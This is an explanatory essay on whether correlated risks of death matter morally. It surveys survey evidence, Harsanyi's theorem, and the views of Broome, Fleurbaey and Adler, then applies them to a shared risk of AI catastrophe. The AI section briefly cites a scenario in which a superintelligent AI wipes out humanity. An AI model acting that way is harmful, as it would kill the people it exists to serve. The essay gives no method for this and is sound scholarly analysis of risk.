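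In a health study, Attema and colleagues asked university students about two groups who would each live for either 30 or 40 years. In one option, a coin toss decided which group got the longer lives. In the other, it decided whether both groups got 40 years or both got 30. Each group's chances were the same in both options. The researchers found weak evidence that students preferred the unequal outcomes, and much stronger evidence that they disliked unequal chances. Attema and colleagues also describe a face-to-face survey of a representative Spanish sample by Ignacio Abásolo and Aki Tsuchiya (2020). Its respondents minded unequal outcomes less than social risk for health, but more for income.

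A recent British survey seems at first to support egalitarians more strongly. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues asked 300 people in April 2025 to choose policies for a society they would live in themselves. One question offered a choice between leaving everyone ill and lonely and adopting a policy under which most people's lives would get somewhat better but the rest would die. The median respondent treated each death as a loss about 31 times as large as one person's gain from the policy. When the same people considered a medical gamble for themselves, the ratio was only 2.2.

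This doesn't isolate correlation, because the status quo involves no risk and the policy gives everyone a chance of dying. To test for a preference for shared fates, the researchers would have needed a third option in which either everyone improved or everyone died. If respondents judged that option as they judged their own medical gamble, they would prefer it to the unequal policy. But they might be far more cautious about gambling with an entire society, so we can't infer their preference from their answers about themselves.

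### Why the answers differ

Many of these questions contrast a certain number of deaths with a chance that nobody dies. People may choose the gamble because they hope everyone will survive, or because they don't want to doom anyone, and neither reason implies that they like a wide spread in the number of deaths. Hammerton's question gives people about as much reason to make the opposite choice, since a respondent who thinks about the 26% chance of several deaths will prefer to lose just one person. A better test would compare 20 certain deaths among 100 people with an even chance of 10 or 30 deaths, with the victims chosen at random. Each person's risk would be 20% under either option, and some people would be certain to die.

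Certainty can't be the whole explanation, though. Rheinberger and Treich describe two studies, by Marcus Abrahamsson and Henrik Johansson (2006) and by Rheinberger, in which subjects had to make pairs of *risky* options equally good by adjusting the number of deaths. Most of the subjects' answers still implied catastrophe acceptance.

David Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people care less about saving a given number of lives when more lives are at risk, which they called "psychophysical numbing". If a thousand deaths feel less than ten times as bad as a hundred, a person will seem catastrophe accepting even if she would reject that attitude on reflection. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, but Cass Sunstein also found catastrophe acceptance when he asked about hazards that might kill up to 200 million people. Catastrophe acceptance is surprising because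 people usually give small probabilities too much weight in gambles over money, which should make rare disasters seem worse. Rheinberger and Treich think other psychological effects probably outweigh this tendency.

Preferences also depend on the kind of hazard. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion in a study of power generation that included nuclear accidents, which people dread and have little control over. Rheinberger found catastrophe acceptance for road accidents, where drivers feel more in control. His subjects also said that planners should answer for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. So a respondent who gives priority to small accidents may be judging who is to blame, without thinking the deaths themselves are worse.

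### What the answers can support

Some economists think moral theories should take account of such findings. Attema and colleagues cite James Konow's view that a theory of how we should distribute things has to draw on the values people actually hold. Rheinberger and Treich are more cautious, noting that the life-and-death choices are hypothetical, that few people are used to thinking like a social planner, and that subjects usually ignore what the policies would cost.

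The disease problem shows that a majority preference may prove little. The certain option means 200 survivors and 400 deaths under either wording, so a respondent who would switch programmes when the wording changes has no settled view about correlation. We could trust one wording more than the other, but we would need an argument for that, and our conclusion would rest mostly on that argument rather than on the responses.

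Even a stable preference that the miners share a fate might not support the egalitarian view. Someone may hold it because she dislikes inequality, because she wants to spare the survivors grief, or because she hopes to save all the miners, and only the first reason supports that view. To separate these reasons, a researcher would have to tell respondents that survivors will be equally well off whatever happens to the others, and then check that respondents believe it. Respondents would find such a case hard to imagine.

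The surveys are better evidence about claims about the public itself. A regulator who sets much stricter limits for large accidents cannot justify them by saying that people want them, because most of the studies suggest they don't. She would need to show that the limits prevent further harms, or that people dread the hazard enough for the dread to count as a harm.

Utilitarians and prioritarians consider Ann and Bob's three tables equally good, but when researchers offer similar choices, most respondents prefer one option. This is awkward for both views. However, respondents disagree about which option is better, so they can't all be right. Indifference could still be correct if half of them were mistaken in each direction.

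## Which moral principles settle whether correlation matters?

Respondents disagree about cases like Ann and Bob's, so we need arguments to choose between the three tables. The shortest argument for indifference starts from the idea that one prospect can't be better than another overall unless it is better for somebody.

### The Pareto argument

The argument has two premises:

1. How good a prospect is for a person depends only on her own individual risk.
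2. Two prospects that are equally good for every person are equally good overall. This principle is *ex ante Pareto indifference*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of living or dying in all three tables, so by the first premise the tables are equally good for each of them. By the second premise, the tables are equally good overall. The same reasoning applies to any two prospects with the same individual risks, so the two premises imply that correlation never matters.

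The argument does not require the social evaluator to take expectations across states, so anyone who thinks correlation matters must reject one of the premises. Broome's work suggests a way to reject the first, and Fleurbaey rejects the second.

Ex post prioritarians also reject the second premise but accept the conclusion. They prefer a sure 0.4 for each person to an even chance of 1 or 0, even though the gamble is better for everyone. They accept only the weaker principle, which Adler calls *Decomposability*, that two prospects are equally good if each person faces the same risk in both. But this principle is the same as insensitivity to correlation, so they need a separate argument for it.

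### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi showed what follows if we add that the social evaluator maximises expected utility. Suppose that each person ranks prospects by the expectation of some utility function $U_i$, and that the evaluator does the same with her own function $W$. If she also respects the Pareto principle, then

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant and the $a$'s are weights. Mongin and Pivato explain that Pareto indifference alone is enough for this formula, but it allows zero or negative weights. To get positive ones, we have to add that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

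The proof looks for pairs of lotteries between which every individual is indifferent. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains in a sketch of this step, the evaluator must then be indifferent too, which fixes her utility for an outcome as the same combination that holds for the individuals. For example, take an outcome in which Ann has 3 and Bob has 2, and set the value of both having 0 at zero. Compare two lotteries:

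- a 1/5 chance of this outcome, and otherwise 0 for both;
- a 3/5 chance that Ann alone has 1, and a 2/5 chance that Bob alone has 1.

Ann can expect 0.6 in each lottery and Bob can expect 0.4, so both are indifferent. The evaluator must therefore give the lotteries the same value, and since she takes expectations,

$$\tfrac15 W(3,2) = \tfrac35 W(1,0) + \tfrac25 W(0,1).$$

Multiplying by 5 shows that the outcome is worth $3W(1,0) + 2W(0,1)$, a weighted sum of Ann's well-being and Bob's. We can find a similar pair of lotteries for any other outcome.

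The earlier proof about swapping Bob's outcomes showed only that the social evaluation is a sum of one term per person, and each term could be nonlinear. Harsanyi's lotteries give Ann the same expectation but different individual risks (in the first she might get 3, in the second at most 1), so indifference between them forces the terms to be linear. Correlation can therefore be irrelevant without social expected utility. Adding social expected utility makes the evaluation a weighted sum, which rules out any priority for the worse off.

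Weakening the theorem's technical assumptions doesn't help an opponent much. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a version that allows infinitely many people, pairs of prospects that nobody can rank, and some goods that outweigh any amount of others. Pareto indifference still implies that the social ranking can be represented by a linear combination of whatever represents the individuals' rankings.

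The economist Amartya Sen raised a better-known objection. A utility function of this kind represents someone's choices among gambles, but it may not measure how well off she is. If Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being, for example, then adding up utilities isn't utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato observe that even if Sen is right, the evaluator's ranking still comes from a sum with one term per person, each a function of that person's utility. So if each person's utility depends only on her own risk, correlation is irrelevant whether or not the sum counts as utilitarian.

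*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya 2023) raises a related doubt by combining Harsanyi's theorem with a similar one about strength of preference. Hosoya proves that the utility representing each person's choices among gambles must then coincide with the utility measuring how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. This is suspicious, because the two seem quite different. Hosoya attributes the result to Harsanyi's Pareto condition for lotteries, which looks mild but prevents society from being more risk-averse than its members. Catastrophe-averse evaluators and ex post prioritarians both want society to be more risk-averse than its members, so neither would accept the condition.

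### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond used his coin-toss example to object to social expected utility. In the example, a single prize can go to Ann or Bob, and the two outcomes are equally good. An evaluator who takes expectations values a fair coin toss at $\tfrac12 W(\text{Ann wins}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{Bob wins})$, which equals the value of giving the prize to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

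Someone who agrees can keep the Pareto principle and give up social expected utility, as ex ante prioritarians do. She can then care about how chances are divided between people, but she will be indifferent to whether their risks are correlated.

Her view faces a difficulty once the coin has landed. If Ann wins, giving her the prize now means giving Bob no chance, so the argument for tossing the coin seems to apply again, and it would apply after every further toss. Fleurbaey notes that the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer this by letting the decision depend on the past. Bob has already had his chance, so the evaluator needn't give him another. That seems right, but it means that the outcome is better if Bob loses after a fair toss than if he loses without one. We could then include the toss in the description of each outcome and keep social expected utility.

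### Broome: unfairness as a harm

Broome takes this route in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He accepts both social expected utility and a Pareto principle, which he calls the *principle of personal good* because it concerns what is good for people rather than what they prefer. He argues that if Bob never had a chance of the prize, he is treated unfairly, and that this unfairness is itself bad for him, so his well-being is lower than if he had lost a fair toss.

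The same move can make room for egalitarians. Suppose that it is unfair to Ann if she dies while Bob lives, that this costs her 0.2 on top of the loss of her life, and likewise for him. Someone who dies alone then has well-being −0.2 instead of 0:

| | Ann's expected well-being | Bob's expected well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Independent risks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
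| Opposite fates | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

A shared fate is now better for both people, so it is better overall by the Pareto principle, and the evaluator still only adds up well-being. She remains insensitive to correlation as defined at the start, because Ann's individual risk is no longer the same in all three tables. But she does care whether Ann and Bob *die* in the same states.

This risks making the Pareto principle compatible with any evaluation rule. A catastrophe-averse evaluator could claim that death is worse for Ann if Bob dies too, subtract 0.2 from each person's well-being when both die, and conclude that opposite fates are better for both. We could even take Fleurbaey's criterion, enter the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome as everybody's "true" well-being, and present the result as utilitarianism. Fleurbaey observes that some simple ways of building a concern for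 distribution into well-being reproduce ex post egalitarianism. He is more sympathetic to counting the value of having had a chance, since whether Bob had a chance is a fact about Bob alone, but he thinks an evaluator's aversion to inequality should be explicit in her rule.

The principle has content only if we have independent grounds for saying what harms a person. Broome offers such grounds by connecting fairness with claims. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a drug and only Bob receives it, Ann can complain that he got what she was equally owed. If lightning kills Ann and misses Bob, nobody has failed to meet a claim of hers. On this account, a lone death is a special harm in the first case but not in the second, whereas under Fleurbaey's criterion the two cases are the same. Broome's version therefore rules some things out, and it supports a preference for shared fates in a narrower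 range of cases than egalitarians usually have in mind.

To match Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root, the unfairness of dying alone would have to lower the victim's well-being by 0.5, half of what she loses by dying. Ann's expected well-being under opposite fates would then be 0.25, and a 70% chance of death that she shared with Bob would be better *for her*, with an expectation of 0.3. An adviser who cared only about Ann would surely not tell her to accept an extra 20 percentage points of risk so that she wouldn't die while Bob lived. If the harm were 0.02, she should accept at most one extra point. That is easier to believe, but it supports only a slight preference for a shared fate.

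### When people care about one another's fates

Broome's principle covers only what is good for people. Other versions of Pareto defer to their preferences, and people may care about correlation even when it makes no difference to their own lives. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cleo each have a 1/2 chance of dying, and that each would like the other two to share a fate. We can represent this by adding 0.1 to a person's utility whenever the other two both live or both die:

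| | All three share a fate | All three face independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility from own outcome | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility from the others' sharing a fate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total for each person | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Everyone prefers the first prospect, so an evaluator who respects unanimous preferences must prefer it too. But under Mori's principle of individual sovereignty, society adds up only what people get from their own outcomes, so it must be indifferent between the prospects. Mori accepts this and gives up even the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same prospect. One reason is to block paternalism. If preferences about other people's lives count in full, they can justify forcing someone to save for retirement, or stopping her from gambling, when only her own interests are at stake. Another reason, which Mori credits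 to the economist Paul Milgrom, is to avoid double counting. If Cleo wants Ann to do well and we count both Ann's well-being and Cleo's wish, Ann's well-being enters the sum twice.

An evaluator who keeps the Pareto principle ends up at the other extreme, according to a 2026 result by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio that Mori reports. The result concerns people whose utility adds a concern for everyone's consumption to a concern for their own. If social welfare rises with each person's utility, these people's preferences about society determine almost all of social welfare. Whether society should favour shared fates would then depend on what its members happened to want for one another.

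Mori's theorem assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome correlates with other people's. Some such limit is unavoidable, because individual sovereignty can otherwise make conflicting demands. Suppose Ann wants to share Bob's fate, while Bob wants his fate to be the opposite of Ann's. Moving from opposite fates to a shared fate doesn't change Bob's individual risk, so individual sovereignty would let Ann decide. But it doesn't change Ann's individual risk either, so Bob should also decide, and society can't follow both of them. The correlation between their fates concerns them both, so a right to decide one's own affairs can't cover it.

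### Overriding unanimous consent

Fleurbaey disputes only the second premise of the Pareto argument. Ann and Bob can each expect 0.5 whether they face opposite fates or both get a sure 0.5, so by Pareto indifference the two prospects are equally good. But under opposite fates one of them is certain to end up with 0, and that person would have been better off with the sure 0.5. Neither objects in advance because neither knows who it will be.

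The evaluator doesn't know how the coin will land either, but Fleurbaey argues that she doesn't need to. She already knows that one person will have 1 and the other 0. She would learn only the loser's identity from the coin toss, and that doesn't matter to an impartial evaluator. She is therefore in the same position as someone with full information, who would see that the sure 0.5 is better for one person and worse for the other. Welfare economists normally give more weight to informed preferences than to uninformed ones, and Fleurbaey's evaluator sides with the informed preference of the person who will lose.

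This doesn't yet favour a shared fate. Under a shared fate, the evaluator doesn't know the final distribution, because both people may live or both may die. Since she knows nothing relevant that Ann and Bob don't, Fleurbaey thinks she should defer to their expectations in this case and treat a shared fate as just as good as a sure 0.5 for each. The sure 0.5 is better than opposite fates, so a shared fate is also better than opposite fates.

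The argument has consequences for insurance. In one of Fleurbaey's examples, a person's well-being is the logarithm of her health multiplied by her consumption. Suppose that one of two people will have health 4 and the other health 1, with equal chances, and that each can consume 100. A scheme would transfer 20 from the healthy person to the sick one:

| | Healthy person | Sick person | Each person's expectation in advance |
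|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 5.99 | 4.61 | 5.30 |
| Transfer of 20 | 5.77 | 4.79 | 5.28 |

Neither person would buy this insurance in advance, because an extra unit of consumption is worth no more to her when she is sick than when she is healthy. Afterwards, the sick person will wish she had it. An evaluator who used the Gini function in each state would make the insurance compulsory, because the insurance raises the Gini value from 4.95 to 5.03.

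Defenders of Pareto can reply that Ann and Bob know everything the evaluator knows, including that one of them will lose. Each has taken into account the chance of being the loser and considers the gamble no worse than the sure option. Somebody with full information would see a conflict of interests, but that information wouldn't determine how to resolve it. A utilitarian who knew how the coin would land would still think that 1 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 0.5 each. To side with the loser, the evaluator must already be averse to inequality, and the Pareto argument is partly a challenge to that aversion.

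This reply seems correct but incomplete. Fleurbaey's argument can't persuade a utilitarian, but someone already convinced that equal outcomes are better can use it to explain how she can override unanimous expectations without treating people's interests as unimportant.

Another defence of Pareto is based on responsibility. If people have a right to take risks, perhaps they should live with the results. Fleurbaey answers that a person may be responsible for which gamble she takes but not for how it turns out, so responsibility is no reason to disregard her bad luck. The defence also wouldn't apply to Ann and Bob, who never chose their risks.

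### Ignoring people whom a choice doesn't affect

An ex post prioritarian can accept Fleurbaey's case against Pareto and still defend her indifference to correlation. Suppose that Bob will live if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails, whatever we do. We can choose only whether Ann lives on heads, so that the two share a fate, or on tails, so that they have opposite fates. If Bob were certain to live, this choice wouldn't matter, because Ann's chance is 1/2 either way. Our choice doesn't affect Bob in any state, so perhaps we may ignore him. If so, how their fates are correlated doesn't matter here either.

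Correlation is irrelevant if we accept *separability across people*, the principle that we may always ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. Egalitarians reject this principle, since for them how good it is that Ann lives depends partly on what happens to Bob. Fleurbaey thinks rejecting it is reasonable in this case, because Ann's and Bob's fates together determine what the evaluator knows about the final distribution.

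It is harder to defend when Bob faces no risk at all. Suppose that his well-being is fixed, and that Ann can have either a sure 0.4 or an even chance of 1 or 0. Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root gives these values:

| | Ann has a sure 0.4 | Ann has an even chance of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has 0 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Bob has 1 | 0.67 | 0.625 |

Ann should take the gamble if Bob has 0 and refuse it if he has 1. To see why, let $a$ stand for Ann's well-being and $b$ for Bob's. The value of a prospect is

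$$\tfrac14\big(E\,a + 2\sqrt b\,E\sqrt a + b\big).$$

The first term is higher for the gamble, and the second is higher for the sure option. The second term gets more weight the better off Bob is. Ann's choice doesn't affect Bob, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from his presence about how equal the final distribution will be. As Fleurbaey admits, the earlier defence of considering him therefore doesn't work here.

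In real life, he adds, the only people who face no risk are the dead. The criterion can therefore make the choice between two safety policies depend on how well people lived in ancient Rome. An evaluator could avoid this by counting only present and future people. But then her ranking of the same plans could change just because some people had since died.

Fleurbaey proves that the problem goes deep. Consider the principle that when some people share the same risk and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk, we should follow the expected well-being of those at risk. It seems hard to deny, because the group at risk is unanimous and nobody can say in advance that any of them will lose. But the principle conflicts with even the mildest aversion to inequality:

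| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 2 for certain | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Ann gambles | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 |
| They share a gamble | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Ann's gamble raises her expectation slightly above 2, so by the principle it is better than 2 for certain. The shared gamble lowers both expectations slightly below 2, so it is worse than 2 for certain and therefore worse than Ann's gamble. Yet an evaluator who uses the square root judges the shared gamble's outcome better in both states, at 2.99 and 0.99 compared with about 2.92 and 0.57 for Ann's gamble. By dominance, this evaluator can't rank the shared gamble lower. For an evaluator less averse to inequality, we can create the same conflict with a margin smaller than 0.01. Fleurbaey shows that only weighted utilitarian sums satisfy both dominance and the principle, apart from how they break ties.

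He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion, but he suggests some ways to accept it. A concern about past generations may be less strange than it sounds. If the evaluator weights people by rank, later generations can take any risks they like as long as they are sure to stay better off than their ancestors and the risks don't change their ranks among themselves. Past generations matter only when later ones might end up worse off than they were, which resembles the popular idea that development should be sustainable. But this doesn't explain why Ann should be more willing to gamble when an unrelated person fared badly.

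### Ignoring how well the dead lived

A weaker requirement is that the well-being of the dead should make no difference to how we rank present choices. In 2013, Fleurbaey and the economist Stéphane Zuber asked which versions of the expected equally distributed equivalent satisfy it. They found only two kinds, the utilitarian average and a multiplicative form. If everyone counts equally, the inequality-averse multiplicative form values an outcome at

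$$e = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^n (u_i + c)\Big)^{1/n} - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that keeps every factor positive. In other words, we add $c$ to each person's well-being, multiply the results, take the $n$th root and subtract $c$ again. A dead person's well-being multiplies the first part of the formula by the same amount in every state, so it can't change a ranking.

This form favours a shared fate. If $c$ is 0.1, one survivor out of two is worth about 0.23. Ann and Bob's shared fate is then worth 0.5, independent risks 0.37 and opposite fates 0.23. A larger $c$ brings the evaluator closer to utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that the form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's well-being stays within a suitable range. A mirror-image version favours inequality and opposite fates. The multiplicative formula that Bommier and Zuber used for social discounting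 has no $n$th root, and it favours opposite fates when the planner is catastrophe averse.

The formula makes the well-being of the dead irrelevant but not their number, since $n$ includes them. This turns out to matter for correlation. Suppose that Ann and Bob are the only living members of a population of 100, with $c$ still at 0.1. For each prospect, we can work out the sure level for the two of them that would be just as good:

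| | Ann and Bob are the whole population | 98 others have already died |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.500 | 0.236 |
| Opposite fates | 0.232 | 0.232 |

With 98 dead people in the background, the preference for a shared fate almost disappears. As the number of dead grows relative to the number at risk, the ranking approaches that of an ex post prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of $u_i + c$ and is indifferent to correlation. An egalitarian who chose this form to avoid studying the lives of the dead would still have to count them, because their number affects how strongly she prefers that the living share a fate.

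### Adler's defence of prioritarianism

Adler thinks that we should keep separability in full and give up Pareto. His comparison of the main views, with his technical names put into plain words, looks like this:

| | Ex ante Pareto indifference | Dominance | Ignores correlation | Ignores unaffected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
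| Ex post prioritarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent, inequality-averse | No | Yes | No | No |

Utilitarians satisfy every principle, but only by ignoring how well-being is distributed, which Adler considers too great a sacrifice. Nobody who prefers more equal outcomes can satisfy both Pareto indifference and dominance, because Pareto indifference implies that opposite fates are as good as a sure 0.5 for each person, while dominance implies that they are worse. Adler gives up Pareto for much the same reason as Fleurbaey. Adler regards dominance as close to unavoidable for anyone who judges policies by their consequences, because it applies when the evaluator is certain that one policy will turn out better than the other.

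That leaves the choice between ex post prioritarianism and Fleurbaey's criterion. The latter has the advantage of respecting everyone's expectations when they all face the same risk and no inequality can result, though Adler doubts that this advantage is large. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving everyone a well-being of 50,000 and otherwise gives everyone 10, while the alternative gives everyone 50 for certain. The policy has the higher expectation, at about 60, so Fleurbaey's criterion ranks it higher, even though everyone will almost certainly end up worse off. Adler argues that if ignorance of the result weakens people's consent to opposite fates, it should weaken their consent here too.

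But here, unlike under opposite fates, the evaluator isn't certain that anybody will lose. If the numbers measure well-being correctly, the tiny chance of 50,000 is worth the risk for each person. A prioritarian who refuses the risk can't say that she is protecting one person from losing so that another can gain.

On the other side, Adler mentions the practical advantage of evaluating a policy from individual risks alone. Ignoring unaffected people makes the task easier still. Fleurbaey's evaluator could simplify her task by assuming that people's risks are independent, but that assumption would often be wrong. In Adler's example, Nestor and Mia live near the same factory, and a release of toxins could kill them both.

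Adler's main objection to Fleurbaey's criterion uses the maxim that you should act as you know a fully informed adviser would recommend. The adviser ranks outcomes as you do but knows which state is the true one. In Ann's choice between a sure 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0, the adviser will recommend the gamble if the coin will land so that she gets 1, and the sure 0.4 if it won't, whatever Bob's well-being is. Fleurbaey's evaluator gambles if Bob has 0 and refuses if he has 1, so she knows that no fully informed adviser would agree with both of her decisions. Adler gives a similar example with three people, in which changing the well-being of one of them, Ernie, reverses the ranking of two policies, although neither policy affects him.

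An egalitarian can answer that sensible people violate the maxim when it is applied to pairs of decisions like this. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same coin. The first pays £10 on heads and costs you £1 on tails, and the second pays £1 on heads and costs you £10 on tails. You would be wise to accept the first and refuse the second. Yet an adviser who knew how the coin would land would tell you to accept both or refuse both. You depart from the adviser's pattern because the stakes differ, and the adviser tells you only which option is better in the true state, not by how much.

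Fleurbaey's evaluator can say the same about Ann. If Bob has 0, choosing the gamble over the sure 0.4 gains 0.15 when Ann wins and loses 0.1 when she doesn't. If Bob has 1, it gains 0.33 and loses 0.42. Adler would deny that Bob's well-being can change the stakes in this way, but that denial is what he set out to establish. Adler himself says that neither view would be a decisive winner without the argument from the adviser.

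## How do the views judge a risk of AI catastrophe shared by everyone?

The egalitarian preference for a shared fate is hardest to accept when all of humanity would share it. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a disaster on that scale, so AI risk is a good test of the views.

We compare two hypothetical risks to the roughly 8 billion people now alive. In the first, there is a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills all of them. In the second, each person has an independent 1% risk of death. The 1% is illustrative, not a forecast. For now, we hold everything else fixed, so survivors lose nothing when others die, and neither risk affects whether future people exist. Everyone has well-being 1 if alive and 0 if dead.

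The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases. Under the independent risks, the actual number is almost certain to be within 30,000 of that, and the chance that everyone dies is 1 in $10^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Under the shared risk, either nobody dies or all 8 billion people do.

| | Shared 1% risk | Independent 1% risks |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average well-being) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
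| Ex post prioritarian (average square root) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ex ante prioritarian (average square root) | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent (square root) | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Risk-weighted average well-being, with $r(p) = p^2$ | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| Minus the square of the share who die | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

The first three views necessarily rate the two risks equally. The egalitarian in the fourth row thinks the independent 1% risks are as bad as a shared risk of 1.99%. She would accept nearly 80 million more expected deaths so that people live or die together. The evaluator in the fifth row, who gives more weight to worse states, instead thinks the shared 1% risk is as bad as independent risks of 1.99%. The last evaluator thinks the shared 1% risk is as bad as independent risks of 10%, which would almost certainly kill about 800 million people.

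As with Ann and Bob, the egalitarian's preference is much weaker if we count the years people have already lived. If the dead have a lifetime well-being of 0.5, the egalitarian judges the independent 1% risks to be as bad as a shared risk of only about 1.17%.

### What would make people's risks from AI correlated

The simplest source of correlation is a single event that affects everyone. Gilson (2026) reports two such scenarios from the economist Charles Jones. In one, someone uses AI to engineer a virus that can kill everyone. In the other, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice.

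Risks could also be correlated because many people depend on the same system. Developers now build many products on *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular uses. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a few general-purpose models reach many millions of users across many sectors, so a flaw in one can quickly have effects around the world. A developer who has released a model for anyone to download has no practical way to withdraw it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a few similar models will probably power many of the AI agents that act on people's behalf, and that these models' training data overlap heavily.

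Using several AI providers may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The number of providers may therefore overstate how much the models differ.

Much of the research on shared AI systems, however, concerns correlation between *decisions*, not between people's fates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing that when many institutions use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated across them. Suppose three employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. Her chance of being rejected by all three is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they use the same model. The shared model raises her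 own risk of being rejected by all three, so even a utilitarian has a reason to object. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that, in Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's study of matching markets, a shared model can help applicants find viable matches but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers and governments layer independent protections so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail at once only 0.1% of the time. If they share a weakness and always fail together, harm gets through 10% of the time. Correlation between safeguard failures therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, which every view in the table counts as bad. The views disagree only about whether, when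 each person's risk is held fixed, it matters that the same catastrophe would kill many people.

### Why many AI risks would be only partly correlated

A shared flaw wouldn't necessarily harm everyone exposed to it, and exposure is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who never use AI could still suffer if it controls systems they depend on. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a wastewater plant where a faulty AI system releases untreated effluent. The direct harm would be local, but if AI also controlled the water supply that cools data centres, a failure there could disrupt other AI systems and spread much further.

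Killing everyone is also much harder than killing many people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in scattered places and different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show this.

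We can represent partly correlated risks by a catastrophe that strikes with probability $q$ and kills a random share $s$ of the population. If $q$ times $s$ is always 1%, each person's risk stays the same:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Share killed | Correlation between two people's deaths | Expected equally distributed equivalent | Risk-weighted average | Minus the squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
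| 1% | Everyone | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | −0.01 |
| 2% | Half | 0.49 | 0.985 | 0.9802 | −0.005 |
| 10% | A tenth | 0.09 | 0.981 | 0.981 | −0.001 |
| 100% | A hundredth | about 0 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | −0.0001 |

If a catastrophe would kill a share $s$ of the population, the square-root egalitarian's value is $0.98 + 0.01s$, so she loses half of the benefit of a shared fate when it would kill half of the population instead of all of it. The two catastrophe-averse evaluators disagree about how much worse extinction is than a smaller, more probable catastrophe. The one who squares the share of people killed considers a 1% chance of extinction twice as bad as a 2% chance that half the population dies. The one who weights states by rank considers them almost equally bad, because she gives extra weight to the worse *states* and both disasters are among the worst 2%. Her value changes mainly when the catastrophe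 becomes much more probable and much smaller.

### Effects on survivors and institutions

So far, we have assumed that a death harms only the person who dies. But a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave the survivors without many of the doctors, farmers, engineers and officials they depend on. An additive evaluator can count these harms, as she could when the village lost its clinic and school.

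Adler shows how to do this when one person's well-being depends on how long another person lives. In his example, Darsh's health will be worse if Mario dies. The evaluator lists the possible combinations of outcomes for the two men and estimates the probability of each. From these probabilities she works out each man's chance of each level of well-being, then adds as usual. Correlation therefore affects the calculation before the addition, as it did when Ann and Bob would have grieved for each other.

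For a larger population, Adler divides people into groups whose members are unaffected by how long anyone outside the group lives. For everyday accidents, a family might be such a group. But if a catastrophe could destroy the world's food supply or power grids, the whole population might have to count as one group. Additive views would then lose their practical advantage, which is that a regulator can evaluate each person's risk without asking who else might die.

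### The loss of future people

Extinction leaves no survivors to harm, but it also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. If we count the value of those lives, we can combine the effects in one formula. Let $\ell$ be each survivor's loss, as a fraction of what a person loses by dying. Let $x$ be the chance that the catastrophe leads to extinction, and let $f$ be the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent, divided by the value of everything that the present population would lose by dying. A utilitarian's expected loss is then

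$$L = q\,\big[\,s + (1-s)\,\ell + x f\,\big],$$

where a loss of 1 is as bad as the deaths of all 8 billion people, setting aside any effects on others. The three terms inside the brackets represent the dead, the survivors and future people. An ex post prioritarian can use the same formula if she measures losses after applying her curve to well-being.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a catastrophe kills half of a population of 8 billion, each survivor suffers a loss one fifth as bad as death, and extinction is impossible. The loss is $0.02 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)$, or 0.012, which is as bad as 96 million deaths, compared with 80 million if only the deaths are counted. If the survivors of such a catastrophe would also have a 5% chance of eventually dying out, and $f$ is 2, the loss rises to 0.014, which is as bad as 112 million deaths.

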